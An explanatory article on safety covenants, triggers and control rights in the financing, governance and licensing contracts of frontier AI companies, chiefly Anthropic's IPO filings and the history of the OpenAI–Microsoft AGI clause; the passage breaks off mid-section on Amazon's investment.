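# Safety covenants and triggers in the financing, governance and licensing contracts of frontier AI companies

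## The contracts of a frontier AI laboratory and their safety terms

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. These companies get much of what they need, such as chips, data centres and money, through contracts with others, and some of these contracts contain terms about safety. A *safety covenant* is a promise in a contract to do, or not do, something for the sake of safety. A *trigger* is an event named in the contract that changes the parties' rights or duties if it occurs. The best-known trigger is the AGI clause in the contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which the two companies' rights would change once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of work).

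Most triggers concern ordinary commercial matters such as revenue, delivery dates or credit ratings. Lawyers have drafted these for a very long time, so they are the easiest examples to learn from.

### The parties and what they sign

A company is created by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a state, usually Delaware for large American companies. The charter sets the classes of shares and who elects the directors, and it binds the company, its directors and its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before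 selling shares to the public. After the planned listing, Anthropic's founders will hold just over half of the votes on most matters, while a trust of outsiders with no financial stake elects most of the directors. At OpenAI, a non-profit oversees the business.

Investors sign investment agreements that set a price for shares or for notes (loans that may later turn into shares). These agreements often also specify when later instalments are due and which decisions need the investor's consent.

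Computing contracts can be bigger than the investments. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, by April 2036. It must pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Explained*, and it cannot cancel unless Amazon commits a material breach. Other suppliers offer easier exits. For example, Muppidi and Hirsch reported in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic can end its lease of computing power from SpaceX on 90 days' notice, starting in 2027.

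Customer licences usually include the developer's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. They also set out who bears the losses if a model does harm. Anthropic warns in its summary of risks that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient". International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes this beside a warning that the models may take harmful actions.

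The state is involved mainly through attorneys general, the chief law officers of the American states, who also supervise charities. In April 2025 the signatories of a public letter, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block OpenAI's plan to take control of the business away from its non-profit parent. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* opens with this episode. If an attorney general has such objections, a company can respond with an undertaking, a written promise to the officer about how it will behave.

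The same firm may sign several of these documents, which complicates enforcement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic describes the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". A supplier with a good claim against Anthropic for breach of contract may also own part of Anthropic, and a lawsuit that damages the company would damage the supplier's stake.

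### Terms that are easy to confuse

Suppose an investor has agreed to pay an AI developer $1 billion next year. In return, the developer might promise to have an outside laboratory test every model before release. This promise is a *covenant*. If the developer releases an untested model, it breaks the contract and the investor can sue. Alternatively, the two might agree that the investor owes the money only after the outside laboratory has tested the next model. The test is then a *condition*, an event that must occur before a party owes performance. If the test doesn't happen, the investor keeps its money, but neither party has broken the contract. Amazon's financing for Anthropic is conditional in this way. Mint reported that it was worth up to $15 billion, in $5 billion tranches that depend on Anthropic meeting milestones for computing capacity.

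Some triggers are conditions, but others change duties already in force. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips. Anthropic owes the rent either way, but a trigger in the agreement can make deferring it more expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the text of the agreement that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". The higher rate applies if Anthropic fails to meet revenue conditions, and Broadcom's notes may then convert into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a report in Fortune.

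A *contingency* is a possible future state of the world for which the parties to a contract have agreed what will happen. A single clause can cover several contingencies, as when a loan agreement sets a different interest rate for each credit rating the borrower might have. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that the interest on Anthropic's $15 billion credit line from a group of banks varies in this way, from 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark at a rating of A to 1.25 points above it at BBB-.

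*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies contract theory to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. It defines what economists call a complete contingent contract as an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this and are therefore *incomplete*, sometimes in ways that are hard to spot. The paper's example is an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at a price of $200. The parties probably did not mean the farmer to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the order makes no exception for either case.

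Anthropic's promise to Amazon raises the same sort of question. As Mint describes it, Anthropic pays the minimum however little computing it uses. Read literally, this means Anthropic must pay even in a year when it stops training because a model has turned out to be dangerous. Nobody can tell from the minimum-spending term alone whether the two companies discussed that case and agreed on the answer, or whether it never came up.

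A *control right* is the power to decide matters that a contract leaves open, or, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) put it in a condensed version of the same paper, authority over actions in circumstances that no enforceable contract governs. "The developer shall not release a model that fails test X" is a covenant, whereas "The board may delay any release" is a control right, which the board can use without a triggering event. Weiss cautions that board seats and vetoes are only the formal kind of control in AI companies. An investor or cloud supplier without a vote can still have a great deal of influence if the company would fail without its money or chips.

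A safety term can be written as a *rule*, which fixes its content in advance ("no release of a model that scores above 50% on test X"), or as a *standard*, which leaves the content for somebody to judge later ("no release without appropriate safeguards"). To write a rule, the parties must do the hard thinking before they sign, and they may later find that they chose the wrong test. A standard lets them postpone that thinking, but they may then find that they disagree about what it requires.

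An event is *observable* if the parties can see it, and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to a court or another outsider. For example, a developer and its investor might both watch a model break into a computer network during a demonstration. If the model has been retired two years later and no usable log of the session exists, neither can prove to a judge what happened. The event was observable but not verifiable, so a trigger that depended on it would be hard to enforce in court. If only the developer's engineers had seen the result, it would not even have been observable to the investor, who might never learn that there was anything to dispute.

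### An ordinary loan covenant

A hypothetical company has borrowed $400 million from a bank and earns $100 million a year. In the loan agreement, it promises that its debt will not exceed four times its yearly earnings, and it sends the bank the calculation each quarter. If its yearly earnings fall to $93 million while its debt stays the same, the debt is 4.3 times earnings, and the company has broken this covenant even though it has not missed a payment. The bank may then demand the whole $400 million at once.

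The bank usually waives the breach rather than demand repayment, because the company doesn't have the money and forcing it into bankruptcy could easily cost the bank more than waiting would. In exchange, the bank charges a fee (a quarter of one per cent, say, which here is $1 million) and may require the company to pay no dividends until the ratio is back below four. The limit in the contract therefore didn't determine the outcome at 4.3, but it did make the company ask the bank for a waiver while it could still pay its bills.

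The example contains everything that a working trigger needs, which comes to six parts:

1. The *event* is that the company's debts have become too heavy for its earnings.
2. The *measure* is the ratio of debt to yearly earnings, with a threshold of 4.0 and a test every quarter. Event and measure can come apart. A healthy company might reach 4.3 because of one bad quarter, and a doomed one might sit at 3.9.
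3. The *decider* is whoever establishes that the ratio has crossed the line. Here the company does the sum, its auditors check the accounts behind it, and a court settles any dispute.
4. The *consequence* is that the bank may demand repayment. The word "may" is important, since it gives the bank a choice and hence something to sell. Other triggers operate automatically.
5. The *expiry* is the point at which the trigger stops mattering. This one dies when the company repays the loan, and the bank's waiver disposes of the particular breach.
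6. The last part is *who can enforce* the term. Only the bank can. The company's employees and customers may suffer badly if it collapses under its debts, but they did not sign the loan agreement and generally cannot sue on it.

One trigger in Anthropic's credit line depends on ratings from the three main rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The company gave the banks guarantees and security (claims on its assets if it fails to pay), and these end if at least two of the agencies rate it investment grade, The Business Times reported. The banks and Anthropic therefore don't have to agree on whether Anthropic has become a sound borrower.

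Charters can also contain triggers. Anthropic's founders hold their votes through a special share that belongs to a company of their own. According to International Business Times Australia, if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the share for nothing. This trigger would be hard to dispute because it depends only on the number of founders and the number of days.

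A safety term might read, "The developer shall pause training if a model becomes dangerous." This states an event and a rough consequence but no measure, so the parties would first have to agree on which dangers count and what test result would reveal them. The term also doesn't say who decides whether the model is dangerous or how long the pause lasts. The developer runs the tests and knows the model best, but it also loses money by pausing. An investor could perhaps sue to enforce the term but may prefer that training continue, and the people whom a dangerous model would endanger are mostly not parties to the contract. A safety trigger can still be written, but the drafter has to supply more than for a debt ratio, for which accountants worked out the measure long ago.

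### When a policy binds

AI companies have made many of their safety promises outside contracts. A frontier safety framework, for example, is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. It can be as detailed as a contract, with thresholds, tests and named officers, but the developer wrote it alone and can usually change it alone. Because nobody gave anything in exchange for it, generally nobody has a contractual right to enforce it. A contract has at least two parties, and one party normally cannot change it without the consent of the others.

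A policy most often acquires legal force when a contract refers to it. A usage policy binds a customer once the customer signs a licence that requires compliance with it, and a forbidden use is then a breach of contract. Customers often agree to follow the policy as the developer amends it, which lets the developer change their obligations. An investor could use a contract to bind the developer in turn, by insisting on a covenant that the developer will follow its own safety framework and will not weaken it without the investor's consent. Policies can also gain legal force through legislation that obliges developers to follow the frameworks they publish, or through a company's undertaking to an attorney general that repeats the policy.

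Even a policy outside all of these has some legal weight. A company that falsely tells investors or consumers that it follows a policy may be liable for deceiving them. This liability is narrower than a duty to follow the policy, because the company can avoid it by announcing a change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people also enforce many agreements without courts, through public criticism or by ending a valuable relationship. A developer that quietly dropped a safety promise might lose staff or customers if anyone noticed, so the strength of this deterrent depends on how likely the developer thinks that is.

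### What outsiders can see

The best evidence is the text of the contracts, but until recently very little of it was available. Charters are the exception, because anyone can get one from the state. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (AI Lab Watch) reports the voting thresholds for changing the arrangements of Anthropic's trust, based on a charter obtained from Delaware, but considers most questions still open. Willison (2026) used the same documents to trace the company's stated purpose, which in 2021 was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" and in later versions is the long-term benefit of humanity. He also noted that a public benefit corporation, unlike a non-profit, does not have to make yearly public tax filings.

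Charters also tend to refer to documents that outsiders cannot read. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 7 October 2026) describes an earlier version of Anthropic's charter that required either 61% of the directors or one particular director to approve certain matters. A secret agreement listed those matters. The trust's own agreement was also secret, so loops had to presume that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

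Less than three weeks later Anthropic filed its registration statement, with 33 exhibits. Rijo's inventory of them includes the trust agreement, an investors' rights agreement, the credit agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. This is by far the fullest view the public has had of such a company's contracts, but it is incomplete. SEC rules let a company black out information that it treats as confidential and that is not material, meaning not important to a reasonable investor's decision. Rijo found that Anthropic's redactions include the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the units of capacity behind Amazon's. Of the six parts, a reader can see that there is an event and what follows from it, but not the measure. Rijo's inventory also has no contract for Amazon's cloud services, so the $110 billion promise appears to be public only in Anthropic's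 description of it. Companies generally need not file contracts made in the ordinary course of business, which include most customer licences.

Company summaries are easier to find but deserve more suspicion, even when nobody intends to mislead. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a web page about its governance, says Delaware law permits the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against the public purpose. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes itself as *required* to do so, a duty that a reader of the web page alone would miss.

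A press report is stronger evidence when the reporter has seen the contract or filing than when the report relies on someone's memory of it, especially when the exact wording matters. In September, while Anthropic's draft filing was still confidential, Reuters saw a copy and reported that the founders' single share would carry 50.1% of the voting power, in an article The Straits Times ran as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The published filing has the same figure. Lawsuits are another source, because a party that relies on a contract in court usually has to produce it, although judges can seal the parts that the parties want to keep private.

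OpenAI has made no public filing comparable to Anthropic's. It submitted a draft confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a listing this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Outsiders therefore know about its contracts mostly from its own announcements, the other companies that signed them, court records and the press.

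If no safety trigger appears in the agreements that Anthropic has filed, that is fairly good evidence that those agreements contain no important one, because the company is not allowed to redact a term that would matter to investors. It is little evidence about side letters, customer licences and other contracts that Anthropic did not have to file. For OpenAI, the lack of a visible trigger is much weaker evidence, and a claim that its contracts lack some safety term can usually mean only that nobody has published one.

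## Triggers tied to a level of AI capability

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained in the announcement that it needed a lot of money for computing power and that building its own product would have changed its focus. It therefore intended to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" and let Microsoft take the lead in selling them. The AGI clause originated in the term "pre-AGI", which meant that Microsoft would get what OpenAI built on the way to artificial general intelligence but not AGI itself, which OpenAI would keep.

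The companies rewrote the clause in 2023 and again in October 2025, then removed it on 27 April 2026. As far as anyone outside knows, it never took effect.

### The 2019 licence

The 2019 contract stayed confidential for nearly seven years. It became public as a trial exhibit after Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, sued Altman, Microsoft and others over OpenAI's departure from its founding mission. The case went to trial in April 2026. The 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes almost the same words from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles first published in April 2018.

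OpenAI's 2019 announcement had instead described AGI as a system able to master a field to the level of a world expert, and to master more fields than any one person. A model that did most jobs slightly better than typical staff would meet the contract's definition without being a world expert in anything. Conversely, one that had mastered law, mathematics and six sciences might fit the announcement but be useless for most paid work. A court would go by the contract, but outsiders had to guess what it said until the trial.

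In this first version, the sentence that states the triggering event is also the only known measure of whether it has occurred. No known part of the contract adds a test or benchmark. As The Decoder described the clause in June 2025, OpenAI's own board would decide whether the event had occurred, and its determination would let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access.

The consequence is less clear. A licence to "pre-AGI technologies" sounds like a carve-out, under which Microsoft keeps its rights to everything OpenAI made before AGI but has no right to the AGI itself. Willison describes a more drastic effect, in which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology become "null and void", and *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* also describes Microsoft losing access to the technology in general. The difference matters a great deal to Microsoft because it sells older OpenAI models to its cloud customers,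 and it could continue to do so after AGI arrived under a carve-out but not under a termination.

None of these accounts gives the clause an expiry date. Only the two companies could have enforced it. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls the clause "probably an easy concession to make at the time", which seems right, since in 2019 Microsoft was giving up something that might never exist.

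### The profit test

The concession looked larger once Microsoft's investment had grown to $13 billion. In 2023 the companies signed a new agreement, which they did not publish. Willison quotes a December 2024 report on it by The Information, a technology news site, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. At that time, OpenAI's investors' returns were capped. Under the new agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which was about $100 billion.

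This definition makes sense as a contract term, though it is a strange way to define intelligence. Once investors can get their maximum return, they have much less to lose if OpenAI takes the technology away. The test stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI before it could afford to pay Microsoft in full.

Evidence from the trial suggests that the threshold may also have been rising. California Insider reported that a Microsoft memo of January 2023 put the company's own target return at $92 billion, to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Four rises of 20% would take it to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI threshold followed what the investors could claim, it would have risen by at least 20% a year from 2025. Nobody has published the terms that would show whether it did.

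Steven Levy, in Wired in July 2025, described the clause as having three parts. First, OpenAI's board could declare AGI under the Charter's definition. Second, a test for "sufficient AGI" depended on the profits, and Microsoft had to agree that it was met but could not refuse unreasonably. Third, Microsoft could not pursue AGI on its own. OpenAI later confirmed the third part indirectly when it announced that Microsoft "can now" do so. Levy relied on people who knew the contract, and his account leaves it slightly unclear how the first two parts relate. The phrase "sufficient AGI" suggests that a system had to be AGI first and then also be profitable enough.

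Under that reading, a product that only wrote advertisements would not count as AGI just because it earned $5 billion a year for twenty years. But a system that everybody agreed was AGI might not count either. If four companies built systems that outperformed people at most work, and competed until prices barely covered the cost of computing, OpenAI's system might never earn $100 billion, and Microsoft would keep its rights to the technology.

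The drafters also gave up the main advantage of a financial measure. Auditors can verify profits that a company has made, but "the ability to generate" profits is a forecast. OpenAI would presumably support its declaration with projected sales, and Microsoft could answer with its own projections. Arguing about business plans is perhaps easier than arguing about intelligence, but a judge would still have no verifiable fact to rely on.

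### Hard cases for the definition

The Reuters column asks whether anyone can establish that a system outperforms people without deploying it. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model, finds in tests that it beats professionals in most occupations, and decides that it is too dangerous to release. If "outperforms" means doing better in tests, AGI has arrived and Microsoft has no right to the model. If it means doing better at actual jobs, the model is still pre-AGI technology, and Microsoft may be able to demand a copy despite OpenAI's safety concerns. Only the first reading makes sense for a term that protects the public. It is also the easiest for Microsoft to contest, because all the evidence would come from OpenAI's own tests.

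Reuters also asks what "most people" means. In the published definition, "most" applies to the work rather than the people, which leaves unclear which humans the system must outperform (the average worker or the best one) and how to add up the work. Suppose, for illustration, that computer work accounts for 40% of jobs but 55% of wages, and that a model outperforms people at all of it and at nothing else. That model would be AGI if work is counted by wages but not if it is counted by jobs.

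The count can also shift over time. Once companies can buy bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeepers' wages fall, and bookkeeping makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. In the same illustration, computer work might drop from 55% of wages to 45%, and the model would no longer count as AGI even though it was as capable as before. A careful drafter would fix a base year for the wage shares, as statisticians do for price indices.

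A model that excelled only at programming and finance would not meet the definition under any weighting. It might still pass the profit test, and it might be very dangerous if it could break into computer systems. The definition is a poor proxy for danger because it measures breadth, while a system can do serious harm with one narrow skill.

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could have freed the company from the claims of Microsoft, its largest partner, on its best technology by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. American courts generally expect a party with such discretion to use it in good faith, so Microsoft could have sued over a sham declaration. But it would have had to prove bad faith about a definition on which honest experts disagree. The board also had a reason not to declare AGI, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers and would have needed to replace them.

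Both chief executives have made public remarks that suit their companies' interests. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that the world had hardly noticed, according to Reuters. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed self-declared milestones as "benchmark hacking" and proposed economic growth of 10% a year as the real test. No rich economy grows nearly that fast, so under Nadella's test Microsoft would have kept its rights for a very long time.

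Reuters compares the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft with catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster at the bondholders' expense. Early bonds had loosely worded triggers, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane lasted five years. Drafters have since moved towards measures such as wind speed at a named location. Buyers of drug companies also promise extra payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a set date. In both cases, an outside body with no stake in the contract establishes the deciding fact for its own purposes. No agency certifies AGI, so OpenAI and Microsoft had to arrange for someone to decide whether it had been achieved.

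### The expert panel of October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm. Microsoft withheld it to get the AGI clause removed, The Decoder reported, citing The Information. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish restructuring by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. On 28 October the companies announced a new agreement that kept the clause, but Microsoft had removed much of its effect.

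Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and now include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Reuters puts at about 20%, end at AGI. Its rights to research (the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems) end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

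The announcement does not specify who appoints the panel, how many experts sit on it or what evidence they see. The panel acts only after OpenAI declares AGI, so it can stop a premature declaration but has nothing to verify if OpenAI builds AGI and does not declare it. This meets Microsoft's need for protection against a self-interested declaration, since OpenAI would save $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue once the revenue share ended. The public might have worried more that OpenAI would build AGI without declaring it.

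The measure of AGI is also unknown. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", but they did not give it (OpenAI, 2026). The experts might have been judging AGI by economically valuable work, by $100 billion of profits, or by a combination of the two.

| Part | 2019 | 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI builds AGI | OpenAI builds "sufficient AGI" | OpenAI builds AGI |
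| Measure | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Unpublished |
| Decider | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's agreement | OpenAI declares, then an expert panel verifies |
| Consequence | Microsoft has no licence to AGI | Apparently the same | Exclusivity, revenue share and research rights end; the licence to models continues |
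| Expiry | None known | None known | Research rights end by 2030 and the licence to models after 2032, with or without AGI |
| Who can enforce | The two companies | The two companies | The two companies |
| Evidence | Contract for the measure, press for the rest | Press reports | Company announcements |

Two smaller terms in the October announcement also depend on capability or something close to it. OpenAI may release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they "meet requisite capability criteria". And if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration, its models are subject to "compute thresholds" set well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. OpenAI does not specify the criteria or the thresholds. Still, the second term shows that the companies could write a numerical rule when they wanted one. Engineers can log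 the amount of computing used to train a model, and an auditor can check it.

### Safety term or bargaining leverage

The clause, which kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence, was meant to prevent "commercial exploitation or abuse" of AGI, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*. The trial exhibits make this quite believable, because they show that OpenAI's founders had similar worries years before Microsoft invested. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an email of October 2015 in which Altman proposes a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of technology that might endanger humanity, and a reference to this rule in researchers' employment contracts. In 2017 two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk they feared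 a structure that could give him sole control of AGI. In a 2018 term sheet, OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said that its mission came before any duty to make a profit.

Once triggered, the clause would have left OpenAI's board in control of AGI, but it did not require anyone to run a test, add a safeguard or delay a release. Its value for safety therefore depended on what the board did next. The board could have withheld the system or immediately sold it to anyone, including Microsoft. The clause also did not cover dangerous systems that fell short of AGI. Microsoft had its usual rights to a model that could help design a pathogen but couldn't do most jobs, because such a model counted as pre-AGI technology.

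The main evidence that the clause served as leverage is how the companies behaved. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* observes that OpenAI's power to declare AGI could give it an advantage in renegotiations. Microsoft used its own veto over the restructuring to bargain the clause away. By October 2025 most of the clause's protective effect had gone, since Microsoft could commercialise models made after AGI for another seven years. Some protection may have survived for systems that OpenAI kept in-house, because the announcement counts models intended only for internal use as research, and Microsoft's rights to research would have ended once the panel verified AGI. But the announcement excludes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from research, and Microsoft kept its rights to those. It is hard to tell from this summary whether Microsoft could have demanded the weights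 of an AGI that OpenAI had decided to withhold.

The clause could serve as both protection and leverage. OpenAI could bargain with it only because Microsoft believed it might lose the technology. OpenAI's founders probably did sincerely want to keep AGI out of commercial hands, and the clause probably became more useful as a bargaining chip as the sums of money grew. Nobody outside the two companies had a right to object when they traded it.

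### The removal of the clause

OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal exactly two months after the February 2026 statement that nothing had changed. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might violate its exclusive rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft had considered suing over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the resolution themselves.

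In the announcement of 27 April, OpenAI (2026) does not mention AGI at all. Microsoft keeps a licence to models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published the same terms. Willison and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, both took the phrase about progress to mean that the clause was gone. Strictly, the phrase covers only the payments. The better evidence is the Financial Times article, which reports that the companies scrapped the clause and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position on the reasons. (The same article says that Microsoft will have a non-exclusive licence *after* 2032. The companies' own text says "through 2032", which is the safer guide.)

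"We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," this person told the newspaper. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI earns $50 billion a year and owes Microsoft a fifth of it, or $10 billion. Under the October terms, if the panel verified AGI at the end of 2027, Microsoft would lose $30 billion over the next three years. If the panel never verified AGI, OpenAI would keep paying after 2030, with no end date. Under the April terms, Microsoft would receive the $30 billion for those three years, minus any reduction from the cap, and the payments would then stop. The April terms therefore protect Microsoft from losing the payments early and OpenAI from owing them indefinitely.

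Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a fifth of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI became free to sell through any cloud provider, although its products must normally launch on Microsoft's first. Both companies had another reason to want fixed dates, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters had pointed out before the April deal that an AGI declaration would make a big difference to OpenAI's finances, and investors would have had to guess how a panel of unnamed experts might apply a secret definition of AGI.

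Altman had already told CNBC, after the October agreement, that OpenAI was no longer making deals that end at AGI, because AGI was now a "near-term thing". (Amazon's investment in OpenAI may be an exception, since part of it reportedly could depend on AGI.) The companies could agree on the clause in 2019 because AGI was remote, but by 2026 it seemed close enough that both wanted to be free of it.

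The public lost out when the clause was removed, and neither company had to pay for that loss. While the clause existed, OpenAI had a financial reason to announce AGI and would have had to convince an outside panel that it had achieved it. Now, as Field notes, OpenAI may never have to announce AGI. The April terms also do not contain the word "safety". The October terms promised "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's use of models made after AGI, and OpenAI has not said whether that promise still stands.

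### DeepMind, the Charter and the Deployment Safety Board

Five years before Microsoft's investment, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that also wanted to build AGI. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. According to its source, the agreement gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist. Neither company has published the agreement, so its measure of AGI, its expiry and the board's full membership are unknown, although another source said that DeepMind's three founders sat on the board.

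On paper this term was stronger than the AGI clause. Microsoft stood to lose a licence, while Google would have lost control of the most valuable product of a company it owned outright. But the term looks much harder to enforce, because a subsidiary rarely sues the parent that appoints its directors and pays its lawyers. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure. The founders would have had less reason to pursue those talks if they had thought the 2014 agreement already secured their control of AGI.

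The OpenAI Charter contains a trigger that would operate before AGI is built. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it, because it worries that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says that a typical triggering condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

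The Charter's trigger is timed much better for safety than the AGI clause, because help with a dangerous project is most useful before the project is finished. But a trigger that applies this early has to rely on a prediction. If one forecaster gives a rival a 40% chance and another gives it 60%, no observation available that day can show which of them is right. The rival must also be "value-aligned", and the Charter does not name anyone to judge that, so OpenAI presumably judges its own competitor. If AGI is near, as Altman says, the odds that some rival will build it within two years can't be very low, and OpenAI's opinion of its rivals' values may be all that keeps the promise from applying.

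The Charter is a policy, not a contract, so no rival could enforce the promise. A contract to stop competing would need a willing rival, and two leading companies that signed one might face antitrust scrutiny.

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review new models before release, had a simpler trigger. It applied whenever someone wanted to deploy a model, which happened often and which both companies could observe. No one had to decide whether the model was AGI. The board still applied a standard, because it had to judge whether the model was safe enough, but it could examine a particular system and a particular plan for using it. This arrangement is close to the "second key" in Altman's 2015 email.

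It still failed at least once. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The event had clearly occurred, so a better definition would not have helped. The arrangement seems to have lacked a consequence for skipping the review, or at least one that worried the people running the test. It is not public whether the partnership contract required the board's approval or the companies had merely agreed to seek it. Neither the October 2025 nor the April 2026 announcement mentions the board.

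## Conditions on investment and computing power

As far as anyone knows, Microsoft faced no penalty for skipping the Deployment Safety Board's review. Investors and suppliers of computing power could penalize such a lapse by withholding money or chips that an AI company needs every month. Their contracts already contain many conditions, but the public ones protect returns, sales and delivery dates, and none mentions safety.

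### Instalments, conversion and exit

An investor who pays in *tranches* promises the whole sum at the start but hands it over in parts, each with its conditions. Suppose an investor promises a developer $10 billion in two halves and owes the second half only if the developer's yearly revenue reaches $20 billion. If revenue reaches only $18 billion, the investor can keep the second $5 billion. It can still choose to pay, since a party can normally waive a condition that exists for its benefit.

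A *conversion right* lets a lender swap its loan for shares at an agreed price. A $1 billion loan that converts at $5 a share can become 200 million shares. If the shares rise to $70, the lender converts and holds $14 billion of stock. If the developer is failing, the lender keeps the loan and claims its $1 billion ahead of the shareholders. The parties can also make conversion depend on an event, such as a stock market listing.

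A *termination right* lets a party end the contract. Some contracts allow this only for a stated cause, such as a missed payment, while others let a party leave for any reason if it gives notice.

### OpenAI's restructuring as a condition

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. According to press reports at the time, investors received notes that would convert into shares only if OpenAI restructured and removed the cap on their profits, and the investors could ask for their money back if this did not happen within two years. OpenAI has not published the notes.

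SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, disclosed a similar condition itself. In April 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, partly with money from co-investors, but that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The press later reported that OpenAI could lose $10 billion, perhaps because it counted only SoftBank's own share. OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank paid the rest in December.

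Both conditions protected the investors' claim on future profits. They were also easy to verify, because a company cannot restructure without filing documents with the state. But the deadline put pressure on the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had not signed the agreement, because each month they spent examining the plan brought OpenAI closer to losing SoftBank's money. SoftBank's condition therefore weighed against non-profit control, whether or not SoftBank opposed it.

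### Amazon's $35 billion

*Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (Reuters, 25 February 2026) relayed a report by The Information on a deal still under negotiation. Under the reported terms, Amazon would pay OpenAI $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an IPO. The companies signed two days later, and Amazon filed the letter that governs the $35 billion.

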